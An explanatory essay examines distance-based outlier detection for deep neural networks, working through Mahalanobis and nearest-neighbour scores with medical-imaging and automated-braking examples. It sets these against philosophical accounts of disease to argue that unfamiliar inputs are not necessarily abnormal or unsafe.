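# Outlier detection in deep neural networks: why distance from the training data is a poor guide to what is abnormal or unsafe

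## The reasoning from "far from the training data" to "unsafe"

Outlier detection is the search for observations that do not fit with the rest of a data set. Statisticians first used it to clean their data, dropping stray values before computing a mean. Engineers who build systems on deep neural networks use it to check whether each new input resembles the network's training data. An input that does not is called an outlier, whether or not it is harmful.

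A deep neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs match the correct labels on a large set of examples. Nobody writes down rules for the task. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the field's open problems, because safety engineers normally review a program against its specification, and for a network the training set has to serve as the specification. It is therefore unclear what the network will do on inputs that the training set does not cover. According to *MahaVar* (2026), a paper on distance-based detection, such inputs lead to overconfident and potentially catastrophic predictions.

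A popular remedy is to measure how far a new input lies from the training data and raise an alarm if the distance is large. The paper on *Monitizer* (2024), a software tool for building such alarms, states that if an input comes from outside the training distribution, the network's answer is unreliable, "no matter its confidence". This reasoning depends on several claims about data, networks and consequences, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

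### From an image to a feature vector to an output

In *FRODO*, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50, a standard network design for images that has about fifty layers, to recognise emphysema, a disease that destroys the air sacs of the lung. They trained it on 38,353 frontal chest X-rays, of which 854 were labelled "emphysema".

An X-ray enters such a network as a grid of brightness values. Each layer computes weighted sums over small patches of the previous grid, then applies a simple function to the results (usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). The first layer of the emphysema network produces a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. Later layers have smaller grids with more numbers at each position, going from 56 by 56 with 256 numbers to 28 by 28 with 512, 14 by 14 with 1,024, and finally 7 by 7 with 2,048. A ResNet-50 then averages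 over the 49 remaining positions to produce a single list of 2,048 numbers, called a feature vector. Earlier layers also have feature vectors, which hold more of the image's raw detail, while those from later layers hold more of what matters for the task.

In the last step, the network multiplies every feature by a weight for each class and adds up the products, which gives one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With two classes and scores of 3 and 0, the powers are about 20.1 and 1, so the first class gets a probability of 20.1/21.1, or about 0.95.

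The network cannot decline to answer. An X-ray of a knee passes through the same layers as an X-ray of a chest and also produces two probabilities that add up to one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks usually give one class a high probability when the input is far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the class scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the highest score and the others almost always grows in proportion to the factor. Doubling the scores above to 6 and 0 raises the higher probability from 0.95 to 0.998.

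The theorem is limited for images because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so confidence on an image cannot grow without limit, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a partial fix, adding to the standard classifier an extra output class that comes to dominate the original classes as inputs move away from the data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the highest softmax probability to detect both errors and outliers, but warned that on its own it is a misleading proxy for confidence. Many researchers therefore look at the feature vector, one step before the output.

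### What a monitor adds

A runtime monitor checks each input or output while the system is in use and can reject it. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, stress that the system must also respond when the monitor detects a problem. It may switch to a simpler controller, hand over to a human or brake. Each reaction has its own dangers. A driver may need too long to take over, and a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

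A monitor can examine the raw input, the network's inner layers, its output, or whether the output agrees with a second sensor. Distance-based monitors usually examine the inner layers. The argument is that two networks trained on the same data can behave differently on the same new input, so the data alone are not enough to tell what a particular network has learned.

Designers rarely have examples of unsafe inputs, so they fit the monitor to the training data alone. They run the training images through the trained network and store the feature vectors, or a summary such as their mean and spread. For each new image, the monitor uses one of several formulas to compute the distance between its feature vector and the stored ones, then compares that distance with a threshold. In the emphysema system, the monitor is meant to catch side views of the chest, X-rays of other body parts, and frontal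 images that are very noisy or leave out much of the lung. Çallı and colleagues want a system to send such images to manual review instead of reporting a meaningless score.

*AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea in a more elaborate system, which sorts chest X-rays for signs of fluid in the lung. The system flags every image whose distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the distances in a reference set, and a flagged image cannot receive an automatic label until a further check supports it. By construction, about one in twenty of the reference images also exceeds this threshold. The distance is computed from standard measurements of brightness and texture, not from the classifier's own features.

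The second example is SMIRK, a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for it. Its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a network that looks for a pedestrian. If the network detects one, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, and then a set of rules checks whether the detection is physically plausible (for example, that the pedestrian is not in midair). The car brakes only if both checks pass.

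SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The monitor treats the image as an outlier if the rebuilt copy is poor. A distance score on the pedestrian detector's own features could serve the same purpose at the same point in the chain.

Rejecting an image has opposite effects in the two systems, bringing in a radiologist in the clinic but preventing automatic braking in the car. Borg and colleagues designed the car's monitor to prevent "ghost braking", a full stop for something that is not a person. An earlier design paper on SMIRK, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), described a plan to hand control to the driver when an image was rejected.

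### Five premises

Spelled out, the reasoning from "far" to "unsafe" runs as follows.

1. The training set is a fair sample of what is normal in the domain.
2. The network's features keep the differences that make a case abnormal.
3. The distance gives those differences enough weight.
4. The inputs that score as far are those on which the network errs.
5. Rejecting inputs above a threshold therefore lowers the risk of harm.

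Premise 1 is needed to prevent false alarms, because if whole groups of normal cases are missing from the training set, they will look strange when they turn up. Mohseni and colleagues note that the standard theory assumes the same distribution in training and in use, which is hard to maintain in the open world. In SMIRK, a gap arose despite careful planning. Borg and colleagues required the data to cover the full range of conditions within the design domain and every type of pedestrian in it. They then divided the simulator's eight human figures among separate data sets, so that training used three of them: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business clothes. The child and the construction worker appear only in the data for final verification. The training set therefore contains no children, although a child beside a country road is normal.

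The next two premises concern the opposite mistake, failing to flag an abnormal case. *ReMaD* (2026) states that the Mahalanobis distance, a widely used score, assumes that a trained classifier gathers the samples of each class into a cluster in its last feature layer. Tight clusters help to tell the known classes apart, but the features may not capture anything irrelevant to those classes. A network trained to detect emphysema need not represent a broken rib in its features. If an X-ray with the fracture and one without it produced the same feature vector, no distance formula could separate them.

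Even if the fracture changes some of the 2,048 features, premise 3 requires that the change contribute enough to the overall distance. Suppose the fracture shifts five features by one unit each, while a slightly different exposure shifts 500 features by half a unit each. The fracture then moves the image by about 2.2 units in straight-line distance, and the exposure moves it by about 11.2. Çallı and colleagues began from the hypothesis that outliers produce features "some distance away" from those of ordinary chest X-rays. Which kinds of outlier are far enough away to detect depends on the layer and the distance formula.

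Distance scores can also be defended as a way to detect inputs that the network can't handle reliably, whether or not those inputs involve disease or danger. This defence depends entirely on premise 4. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the belief behind that premise, which is that networks must be good on inputs similar to their training data and should not perform well on others. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes the weaker claim that a network *might* go wrong where no training example is nearby. The difference matters because an output can be correct even when nobody has reason to trust it. Networks also make errors close to the training data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) observes that training sets often contain examples that the trained network misclassifies.

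Premise 4 appears in SMIRK's written requirement that the pedestrian component "shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". This combines a mistake by the network, the false positive, with a property of the image, its lack of resemblance to the training data. The requirement therefore covers mistakes on unfamiliar objects, but not a familiar-looking traffic cone that the network mistakes for a person.

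Premise 5 moves from errors to harm, and whether an error causes harm depends on the rest of the system. Mohseni and colleagues reserve the word "safety" for whole systems and speak of the "dependability" of a model. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a monitor that rejects every input makes the network perfectly safe but useless. A monitor that rejects only some inputs can still cause harm. In SMIRK, once the monitor has rejected an object, it stays rejected whatever later frames contain, so a real pedestrian rejected because of an unfamiliar coat would lose the protection of automatic braking for the whole encounter. The driver could still brake, so Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, but the driver has no remedy against ghost braking. Choosing a threshold requires weighing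 the harm from these two errors, and the distance contains no information about that.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Researchers mostly evaluate distance scores with two metrics. Both use a set of familiar inputs, usually held-out images from the same source as the training data, and a set of outliers that the researchers choose.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar input. Suppose a monitor gives four ordinary chest X-rays the distances 1, 2, 3 and 6, and gives five side views the distances 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The side view has the larger distance in 18 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.90. The two exceptions pair the side views at 4 and 5 with the ordinary image at 6. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every outlier scores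 above every familiar input.

FPR@95 is the share of outliers that a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, so lower is better. With 100 ordinary X-rays and 40 outliers, the threshold would let 95 of the ordinary images pass. If 10 of the outliers also pass, the FPR@95 is 10/40, or 25%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which can be confusing because a "positive" here is an input that the monitor accepts. Ferreira and colleagues count rejections as positives and would report the same result as a 75% detection rate.

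Neither number measures whether the network is right. The label "outlier" depends on where an image came from, so the monitor is expected to reject an outlier that the network classifies correctly and accept a familiar image that it gets wrong. This is Guérin and colleagues' central objection. In principle, the fix is simple. An evaluator can keep the scores but sort the images by whether the network classified them correctly before counting the pairs. The same calculation then tests failure detection, and a score can do well on one sorting and badly on the other.

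Both figures are also unaffected by how often outliers occur in practice. With the threshold above, a hospital that takes 10,000 X-rays, 10 of them outliers, would get about 500 alarms on ordinary images and seven or eight on outliers. The figures also give every case the same weight, although some errors are much more dangerous than others. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive as before, while one that misses a pedestrian may kill someone.

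## What it means for a case to be abnormal

"Abnormal" can mean at least five things. A doctor who calls a scan abnormal usually means that something is wrong with the patient, but a statistician who calls a measurement abnormal may mean only that few others are like it. Premise 1 treats the training set as a fair sample of what is normal, so we have to specify which meaning it uses.

### Five notions of abnormality

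A case is **statistically rare** if few members of a stated population share a stated property. Both have to be stated, because every X-ray is unique if compared pixel by pixel. Rare values also occur when nothing is wrong. In a normal distribution, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, so about 27 of every 10,000 healthy people will have such a value on any one normally distributed measurement. With many measurements, nearly everyone will have an extreme value on at least one. If the 2,048 features of Çallı and colleagues' emphysema network were independent and normally distributed (they are neither), more than 99% of ordinary X-rays would have at least one feature beyond three standard deviations.

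A case is **drawn from another distribution** if its source differs from the source of the training data, either in the cases it produces or in their proportions. This depends on the source, so a single case may not reveal it. A hospital with older patients has a different distribution of chest X-rays from one with younger patients, but many of its X-rays could have come from either hospital.

The statistician Douglas Hawkins, in his 1980 book *Identification of Outliers*, defined an outlier as an observation so different from the rest that one suspects another mechanism generated it. Inferring the mechanism from how unusual an observation looks can fail in both directions. A resting pulse of 40 may come from a loose sensor or a diseased heart, but also from a very fit runner. An X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name results from a clerical error and may look ordinary.

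A case is **dysfunctional or diseased** if some part, such as an organ or a component of the scanner, fails to do what it should. It is **hazardous** if somebody may come to harm, given what the people and machines nearby are about to do. For example, a lorry parked across a lane is a hazard if a car is approaching, but not if the road is closed.

Rarity, distribution and mechanism concern how often a case occurs and where it comes from. Calling a case diseased or hazardous also requires a standard for how organs should work or how much risk is acceptable. A distance score contains no such standard, so any link between distance and disease or danger needs evidence.

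### Outlier, anomaly, novelty and shift

Researchers use the technical terms inconsistently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some studies treat "anomaly", "novelty", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" as synonyms. It uses horses to distinguish the first three. A zebra is an *anomaly*, because it comes from a different distribution. A Falabella, a very small breed of horse, is an *outlier*, because it is an improbable member of the normal distribution. A new breed is a *novelty*, because the distribution of normal horses has changed. A monitor fitted to photographs of large horses might flag all three, even though two of them are horses.

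*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) sorts the same tasks by other criteria, including whether the detector has access to all the observations at once. A follow-up survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), uses "outlier detection" only for tasks where it does, such as cleaning a finished data set. By that definition, a runtime monitor that checks each new image as it arrives does not perform outlier detection.

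The surveys also distinguish two kinds of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves the distribution of labels for a given input, P(Y|X), unchanged. A new scanner may make every X-ray brighter, but a lung with emphysema still has emphysema, so a correct answer exists and the network may well give it. *Semantic shift* is the appearance of classes absent from training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* holds that the network should then make no prediction, since the right label may not be among its options. This advice is too strict for a network that answers a yes-or-no question. Even if no X-ray in the training set showed a broken rib, "no emphysema" can still be the right answer for one that does.

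Researchers disagree about where anomalies belong in this scheme. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) pairs anomaly detection with covariate shift alone, while the 2024 survey divides anomalies into sensory ones, which involve covariate shift, and semantic ones. Neither covariate nor semantic shift implies harm. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists under covariate shift both changes of style, such as a photograph redrawn as a sketch, and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a network.

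### Why rarity and disease come apart

Philosophers of medicine have argued for decades about whether statistics can define disease. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, Christopher Boorse's work has shaped the whole recent debate. *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) begins by rejecting the simplest statistical view, that being healthy means being average, because red hair is unusual but healthy, and atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, is a disease even though nearly everyone has it.

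Boorse's own account applies statistics to how well the parts of the body work. Its reference class is an age group of one sex of a species. The function of an organ is its typical contribution, within that class, to survival and reproduction. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its functions with at least typical efficiency, and a disease is an internal state that reduces some function below that level. The exact level is a matter of convention. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, argues that the theory uses statistics only to set this level and is otherwise about comparing how efficiently parts function.

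The words "at least" matter because a distance score ignores the direction of a difference. A long-distance runner's heart may be far from average, but it is not diseased, because it works better than most. Similarly, Boorse rejects defining disease by unusual structure because unusual structure accompanies superior functioning as much as inferior. Suppose a measure of heart function has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Hearts at 70 and 130 are both three standard deviations from the mean, but only the one at 70 is a candidate for disease.

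Common diseases are difficult even for Boorse, who added a clause to cover environmental damage that affects everyone. They are a greater problem for any method that looks for rare cases. *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (Boorse, 2024) draws on a pathology textbook to conclude that up to half the population has emphysema, mostly without symptoms. A survey it also cites found that only 18 in 1,000 people had ever been told by a health professional that they had it. Tooth decay, another standard example, is less common than philosophers often suppose, but *The dental anomaly* reports obvious decay in just over a third of UK adults.

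A condition can also be rare and harmless. In *situs inversus totalis*, the organs of the chest and abdomen form a mirror image of the usual arrangement, yet patients usually have no symptoms and live a normal lifespan. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, uses the condition to argue that a disorder requires harm as well as dysfunction. In his view, the cilia, tiny moving hairs that set left and right in the embryo, have failed to do their job. Boorse agrees that the person is healthy, but replies that the condition is a normal variant and involves no dysfunction.

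Unusual anatomy can still alert a doctor to a possible problem. Wakefield notes that perhaps a quarter of people with situs inversus have Kartagener's syndrome, in which defective cilia also cause airway disease, and that an incomplete reversal can come with serious heart defects. A doctor who finds reversed organs in a fetus should therefore order further tests to determine whether anything is wrong.

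Of the criticisms of Boorse's theory, the philosopher Elselijn Kingma's bears most directly on training data. In *What is it to be healthy?*, Kingma (2007) imagines treating very heavy drinkers as a reference class of their own. Damaged livers would be typical in that class, so they would count as healthy under Boorse's theory. The theory gives sensible answers only with the right reference classes, and Kingma argues that no empirical fact determines which classes are right. Sex and short-sightedness are both natural and common, so accepting a class based on sex but not one based on short-sightedness already requires a view about what counts as a disease.

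*Health and Reference Classes* (2020) defends Boorse, arguing that the charge of circularity rests on excessive methodological demands. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) takes the other side, pointing to doctors who diagnose low bone density in children and adjust their comparison groups according to what they already know about health. Both sides accept that the choice of comparison group affects what counts as disease. An engineer who fits a monitor to a training set also chooses a comparison group, usually based on which images were available.

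Disease is also different from hazard. In *Boundaries of Disease*, Boorse argues that risk is not part of what makes a condition pathological. On his view, high blood pressure, as medicine currently defines it, is not itself a disease, though it may justify treatment because of what it may lead to. Early emphysema is a disease, even though it may never trouble the person who has it.

### Seven hard cases

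The table applies the five notions to cases from medicine and driving. The chest-scan network is trained on a random sample of adult patients without implants, except in the third row, where the sample includes only men. The driving network is trained on data from clear days, when adults and children wore ordinary clothes.

| Case | Rare? | From another distribution than the training data? | Another mechanism? | Dysfunction or disease? | Hazardous? |
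|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situs inversus totalis | Yes | No, a large random sample would include some | Yes, in the embryo | Not a disease; dysfunction disputed | Usually not |
| Coronary atherosclerosis | No | No | No, the same process is at work in most patients | Yes | In time, for some patients |
| Healthy woman, network trained on men | No | Yes | Arguably, since female development differs | No | Only if the network errs |
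| Pacemaker | Depends on the clinic | Yes | Yes, a manufactured device | Usually in the heart, not in the device | Not on an X-ray; possibly in a magnetic scanner |
| Fog | Depends on place and season | Yes | Yes, droplets scatter the light | No | Yes |
| Pedestrian in fancy dress | Yes, outside carnival | Yes | No | No | No more than other pedestrians, if recognised |
| Child running into the road | Yes, per hour of driving | No | No | No | Yes, severely |

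Some entries depend on how finely one describes the case. Carnival could count as a mechanism of its own, for example. But no reasonable adjustment makes the columns agree. The costumed pedestrian comes from outside the training distribution and is no more dangerous than anyone else, while the running child comes from inside it and needs an emergency stop. (How monitors perform on real road scenes is a separate, empirical question.)

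A badly chosen comparison group can lead to two mistakes at once. Kingma observes that a testosterone level normal for men is generally considered a disease in a woman. A monitor fitted to men's blood tests would therefore flag a healthy woman's level as unfamiliar and accept the diseased one. An experiment on distance scores used images of patients of a sex absent from the training data, and images showing pacemakers, as test outliers. Flagging either kind of image may be correct in the sense that the training set contained nothing like it. It doesn't follow that a patient of the unseen sex is ill, or that a pacemaker is what is wrong with the patient who has it.

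### The training set as a standard of normality

Premise 1 can fail because the training set contains abnormal cases. A network learns to diagnose a disease from examples of it, so the monitor treats those examples as familiar. Suppose a single feature in the emphysema network separated the two classes, averaging 0 for images without the disease and 10 for images with it, and the monitor measured the distance to the nearer average. A textbook case of emphysema at 10 would have a distance of 0. A scan at 5, perhaps from a healthy person with an unusually shaped chest, would have a distance of 5, the largest possible between the two averages. The monitor would accept the diseased lung and flag the healthy one, as designed, because the training set contains many scans like the first and few like the second.

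Kingma's example of heavy drinkers shows the same effect. A liver clinic's archive is close to the reference class she describes, and damaged livers are common in it.

A designer could instead fit the monitor to the 37,499 images in Çallı and colleagues' training set that lack the emphysema label. Typical emphysema would then lie far from the stored features, but the classifier is already trained to detect it, and other diseases would remain in the reference set. Patients without the label may have pneumonia or a tumour, or even emphysema, if the pathologists' estimate is right and most cases cause no symptoms. To obtain a set of healthy lungs, someone would have to examine the patients and remove the diseased ones, which requires a standard of health before the monitor exists. Boorse notes that medical writers similarly exclude diseased people when they say that their published normal values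 describe the average *healthy* person.

Training sets also omit normal cases, as SMIRK's training set omitted children. A larger sample from the same source may not fix this. If a hospital treats only men, a woman's scan will still be unlike the training data, however many more of the hospital's scans are added.

The gaps and surpluses follow from how people collect data. Patients are in an X-ray archive because a doctor wanted to look at their lungs. Suppose 2% of adults have some lung disease and are ten times as likely as others to have an X-ray. The disease will then appear in about 17% of the archive (0.02 × 10 = 0.20, and 0.20/(0.20 + 0.98) ≈ 0.17), which makes it common in the training set. Engineers who record driving data only on clear days, by contrast, make fog look rarer than it is. Cleaning the data can distort it further. If an engineer deletes a genuine image because it looks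 odd, the monitor becomes more likely to flag similar images later.

Premise 1 would fail even with a perfectly representative sample, because such a sample includes abnormal cases. A random sample of all patients contains disease at its natural rate, and a random sample of all driving contains dangerous moments.

### The lack of an alternative

Nobody can list every abnormality in advance, let alone collect labelled examples of each. A chest X-ray may show a swallowed coin, a fault in the detector or a disease that no one has described yet. Without labels for these, engineers argue, difference from the training data is the only standard available.

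This reply has some support from medicine. Boorse describes how a biologist forms a picture of the normal frog by averaging over many frogs, each atypical or damaged in some respect. This works because most parts of most frogs function properly and the defects differ from frog to frog. Distance can likewise be decent evidence of abnormality when the normal cases in a training set resemble one another and the abnormal cases are few and varied.

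The strength of an alarm as evidence depends on how often the monitor flags abnormal cases and how often it flags normal ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are abnormal, and a monitor flags half of them along with 5% of the normal ones. It flags 50 abnormal cases and 495 normal ones, so a flagged case has about a 9% chance of being abnormal, up from 1% before the alarm. That may justify a second look. But if the abnormality is a disease well represented in the training data, the monitor may flag only 5% of the abnormal cases too. A flagged case then still has a 1% chance of being abnormal, so the alarm provides no evidence of disease.

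The claim that no other standard exists is also too strong. SMIRK's designers could write their rule against pedestrians in midair because they knew that pedestrians stand on the ground, without needing labelled photographs of floating people. Similarly, a doctor who knows how organs work can recognise a failing heart without having seen one just like it.

Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that engineers use the training set as a standard because it is available, and that an alarm means only "unfamiliar" until someone shows that it means more. Showing this requires measuring how often the monitor flags abnormal cases and how often it flags normal ones. The first measurement requires labelled abnormal cases, and engineers turned to distance because they lacked them.

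## How distance scores are computed

The simplest distance score is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between a new input's feature vector and the average feature vector of the training data. It treats a difference of one unit the same in every feature. But some features vary far more than others among ordinary inputs, so a difference of one unit may be routine in one feature and extremely rare in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this.

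### Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed the version of the distance score that later work builds on. This version doesn't require retraining the network.

1. Run the training images through the network and average the feature vectors of each class. This gives a mean μᵢ for every class i.
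2. Subtract from each training vector the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix S of the differences. S holds the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair, pooled over all classes.
3. For a new feature vector z, compute the squared distance to each class mean and keep the smallest:

D(z) = minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

The inverse matrix S⁻¹ does the rescaling. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, show how by rotating the axes to directions along which the training features are uncorrelated. If z lies l₁ units from the mean along the first direction, where the training variance is λ₁, and so on for the others, the squared distance is

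l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + l₃²/λ₃ + …

A step of a given size adds more to the sum when it is along a direction in which ordinary inputs vary less.

This can help in the made-up broken-rib example, where a change in exposure moved an X-ray 11.2 units and the fracture moved it 2.2. Suppose the training images were taken at many different exposures, so that their vectors have a standard deviation of 11.2 along the exposure direction and 0.5 along the fracture direction. The change in exposure then adds 1 to the squared distance, and the fracture adds about 20. If all the training images had nearly the same exposure, the change in exposure could again add more than the fracture.

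The monitor has to store one mean per class and one matrix, so the amount it stores doesn't depend on the number of training images. For the emphysema network, which has two classes and 2,048 features, this comes to about 4.2 million numbers.

The formula assumes that the vectors of each class form a Gaussian cloud (a multivariate normal distribution) and that all the clouds have the same spread and orientation. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that if the features have this form, the class probabilities have exactly the form that a softmax layer computes. The converse does not hold, because a softmax layer can be attached to features of any shape, and Lee and colleagues claim only that trained features "might" fit the pattern. As a check, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and matched the accuracy of the softmax layer. This confirms that the means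 are in sensible places but does not test the shape of the clouds.

A single mean is also a poor summary of a varied class. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) contrast an apple with a pride of lions, which varies more, and train a network with more reference points for more varied classes.

Early results were nevertheless impressive. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, scoring by the highest softmax probability accepted 67.5% of the outliers, and scoring by Mahalanobis distance accepted 45.5%. Altering each input slightly before scoring it and combining the distances from several layers reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 3.6%.

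### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network has one class and two features. The training vectors have a mean of (0, 0), and their features are uncorrelated, with a variance of 100 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The training points lie in a long, thin strip along the horizontal axis. Point A, at (15, 0), is inside the strip, and point B, at (0, 0.5), is just above it.

| Score | A | B | Farther |
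|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 15 | 0.5 | A |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 225/100 = 2.25 | 0.25/0.01 = 25 | B |
| The same, with 1 added to each variance | 225/101 ≈ 2.23 | 0.25/1.01 ≈ 0.25 | A |

A is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is unremarkable, and B is five standard deviations away. B therefore has the larger Mahalanobis distance, although A is thirty times farther from the mean in a straight line.

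Engineers add a constant to each variance because the formula divides by the variances, so a small error in the smallest ones changes the result greatly. If the second variance were estimated at 0.001 instead of 0.01 from a sample, B's squared distance would jump from 25 to 250. With too few images, the covariance matrix has no inverse. The emphysema training set has 854 images with the disease, so a covariance matrix computed from these images alone would show zero variance in at least 1,195 of the 2,048 directions. Pooling the classes eases the problem by using all 38,353 images. But even where an inverse exists, computing it can be numerically unstable, as Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*.

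A related remedy is shrinkage, which replaces S with a weighted average of S and a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. In the example, the average variance is about 50. When the second matrix has a weight of 0.1%, B is still farther than A (4.2 against 2.3). At a weight of 1%, A is farther (2.3 against 0.5). With the added constant, the order changes when the constant is about 0.1. So a setting that an engineer chose for numerical stability can determine which input triggers the alarm.

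Neither order is right for every purpose. B should be flagged if the second feature hardly varies because all lungs look alike in that respect. But the feature may hardly vary because every training image came from one scanner, in which case B may be an ordinary X-ray from a different scanner. The covariance matrix could be the same in both cases.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

With hundreds or thousands of features, small chance deviations add up. Ren and colleagues studied this with a network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 images as outliers. On average, the outliers were farther away than CIFAR-100 images only along the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups were about equally far away along the remaining directions, which contributed so much to the sum that they obscured the difference.

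Their remedy subtracts a background distance:

R(z) = minᵢ [Dᵢ(z) − D₀(z)]

Here Dᵢ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class i, and D₀ is the same distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set, ignoring class. Suppose an outlier's Dᵢ gets 40 from the directions that separate the classes and 500 from the other directions, while a familiar image's gets 10 and 540. Dᵢ alone ranks the familiar image as farther away, at 550 against 540. D₀ includes nearly the same 500 and 540, plus a small amount from the class-separating directions, say 4 for the outlier and 5 for the familiar image. Subtracting D₀ from Dᵢ leaves about 36 for the outlier and 5 for the familiar image.

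In the CIFAR experiment, the change raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. In a simulation in which outliers differed from familiar points along a single direction, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 1. The gain disappeared for a large pre-trained network that Ren and colleagues had trained further on CIFAR-100, where the plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the relative distance 0.93. They suspect that the extra training had already removed most of the features that the classes share.

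They also found that the plain distance can get worse at detecting outliers as the classifier becomes more accurate. On a benchmark of genetic sequences, its AUROC fell from 0.66 early in training to 0.53 late in training, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy and ended at an AUROC of 0.69.

The relative score needs a second mean and a second matrix, which doubles the storage for the emphysema network to about 8.4 million numbers. It still assumes that each class is Gaussian, and adds the assumption that the training set as a whole is Gaussian. It also assumes that outliers are unusual in the ways that classes differ from one another. An input that is unusual in a way that doesn't distinguish the classes is far from both every class and the background, so the subtraction cancels most of that distance. With a single class,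 as in the two-dimensional example, the two distances are identical and every input scores zero.

### k-nearest-neighbour distance

Sun and colleagues dispense with the Gaussian clouds. They tested the feature vectors of a trained network and found that those of each class did not follow a normal distribution. Their monitor keeps the training vectors themselves. For a new vector z it computes the Euclidean distance to each of them, sorts the distances, and takes the k-th smallest as the score:

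rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training vector. They chose k by validation and arrived at 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

Because the method uses distances to the training points themselves, it can rank B as farther away than A without a covariance matrix. With 10,000 normally distributed training points in the two-dimensional example, A's 50th-nearest neighbour would be about 0.2 units away, and B's about 0.45.

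The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it applies the same distance scale everywhere, so an ordinary member of a small or scattered class looks like an outlier because its neighbours are distant. For example, the emphysema network's training set contains only 854 images with the disease. With k = 1,000, at least 146 of the nearest neighbours of any new image with emphysema would be images without it.

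Sun and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, their rule makes the same decisions as an estimate of the best possible detector. They assume that outliers are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions of the training data. Real outliers may not be spread so evenly. Knee X-rays, for example, presumably form their own cluster.

The main drawback is storage. The emphysema network would require storing all 38,353 vectors, or about 79 million numbers. A sample may be enough. On ImageNet, a monitor that kept a random 1% of the vectors accepted 54.3% of outliers, compared with 54.7% for one that kept them all. Even the monitor that kept every vector was faster than the Mahalanobis distance, taking 10 milliseconds per image instead of 36.

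In that experiment, which used a ResNet-50 and four sets of outliers, the Mahalanobis distance accepted an average of 87.4% of the outliers. The k-nearest-neighbour score accepted 11% of close-up photographs of textures, its best result, but 78% of photographs of places.

### Feature normalisation

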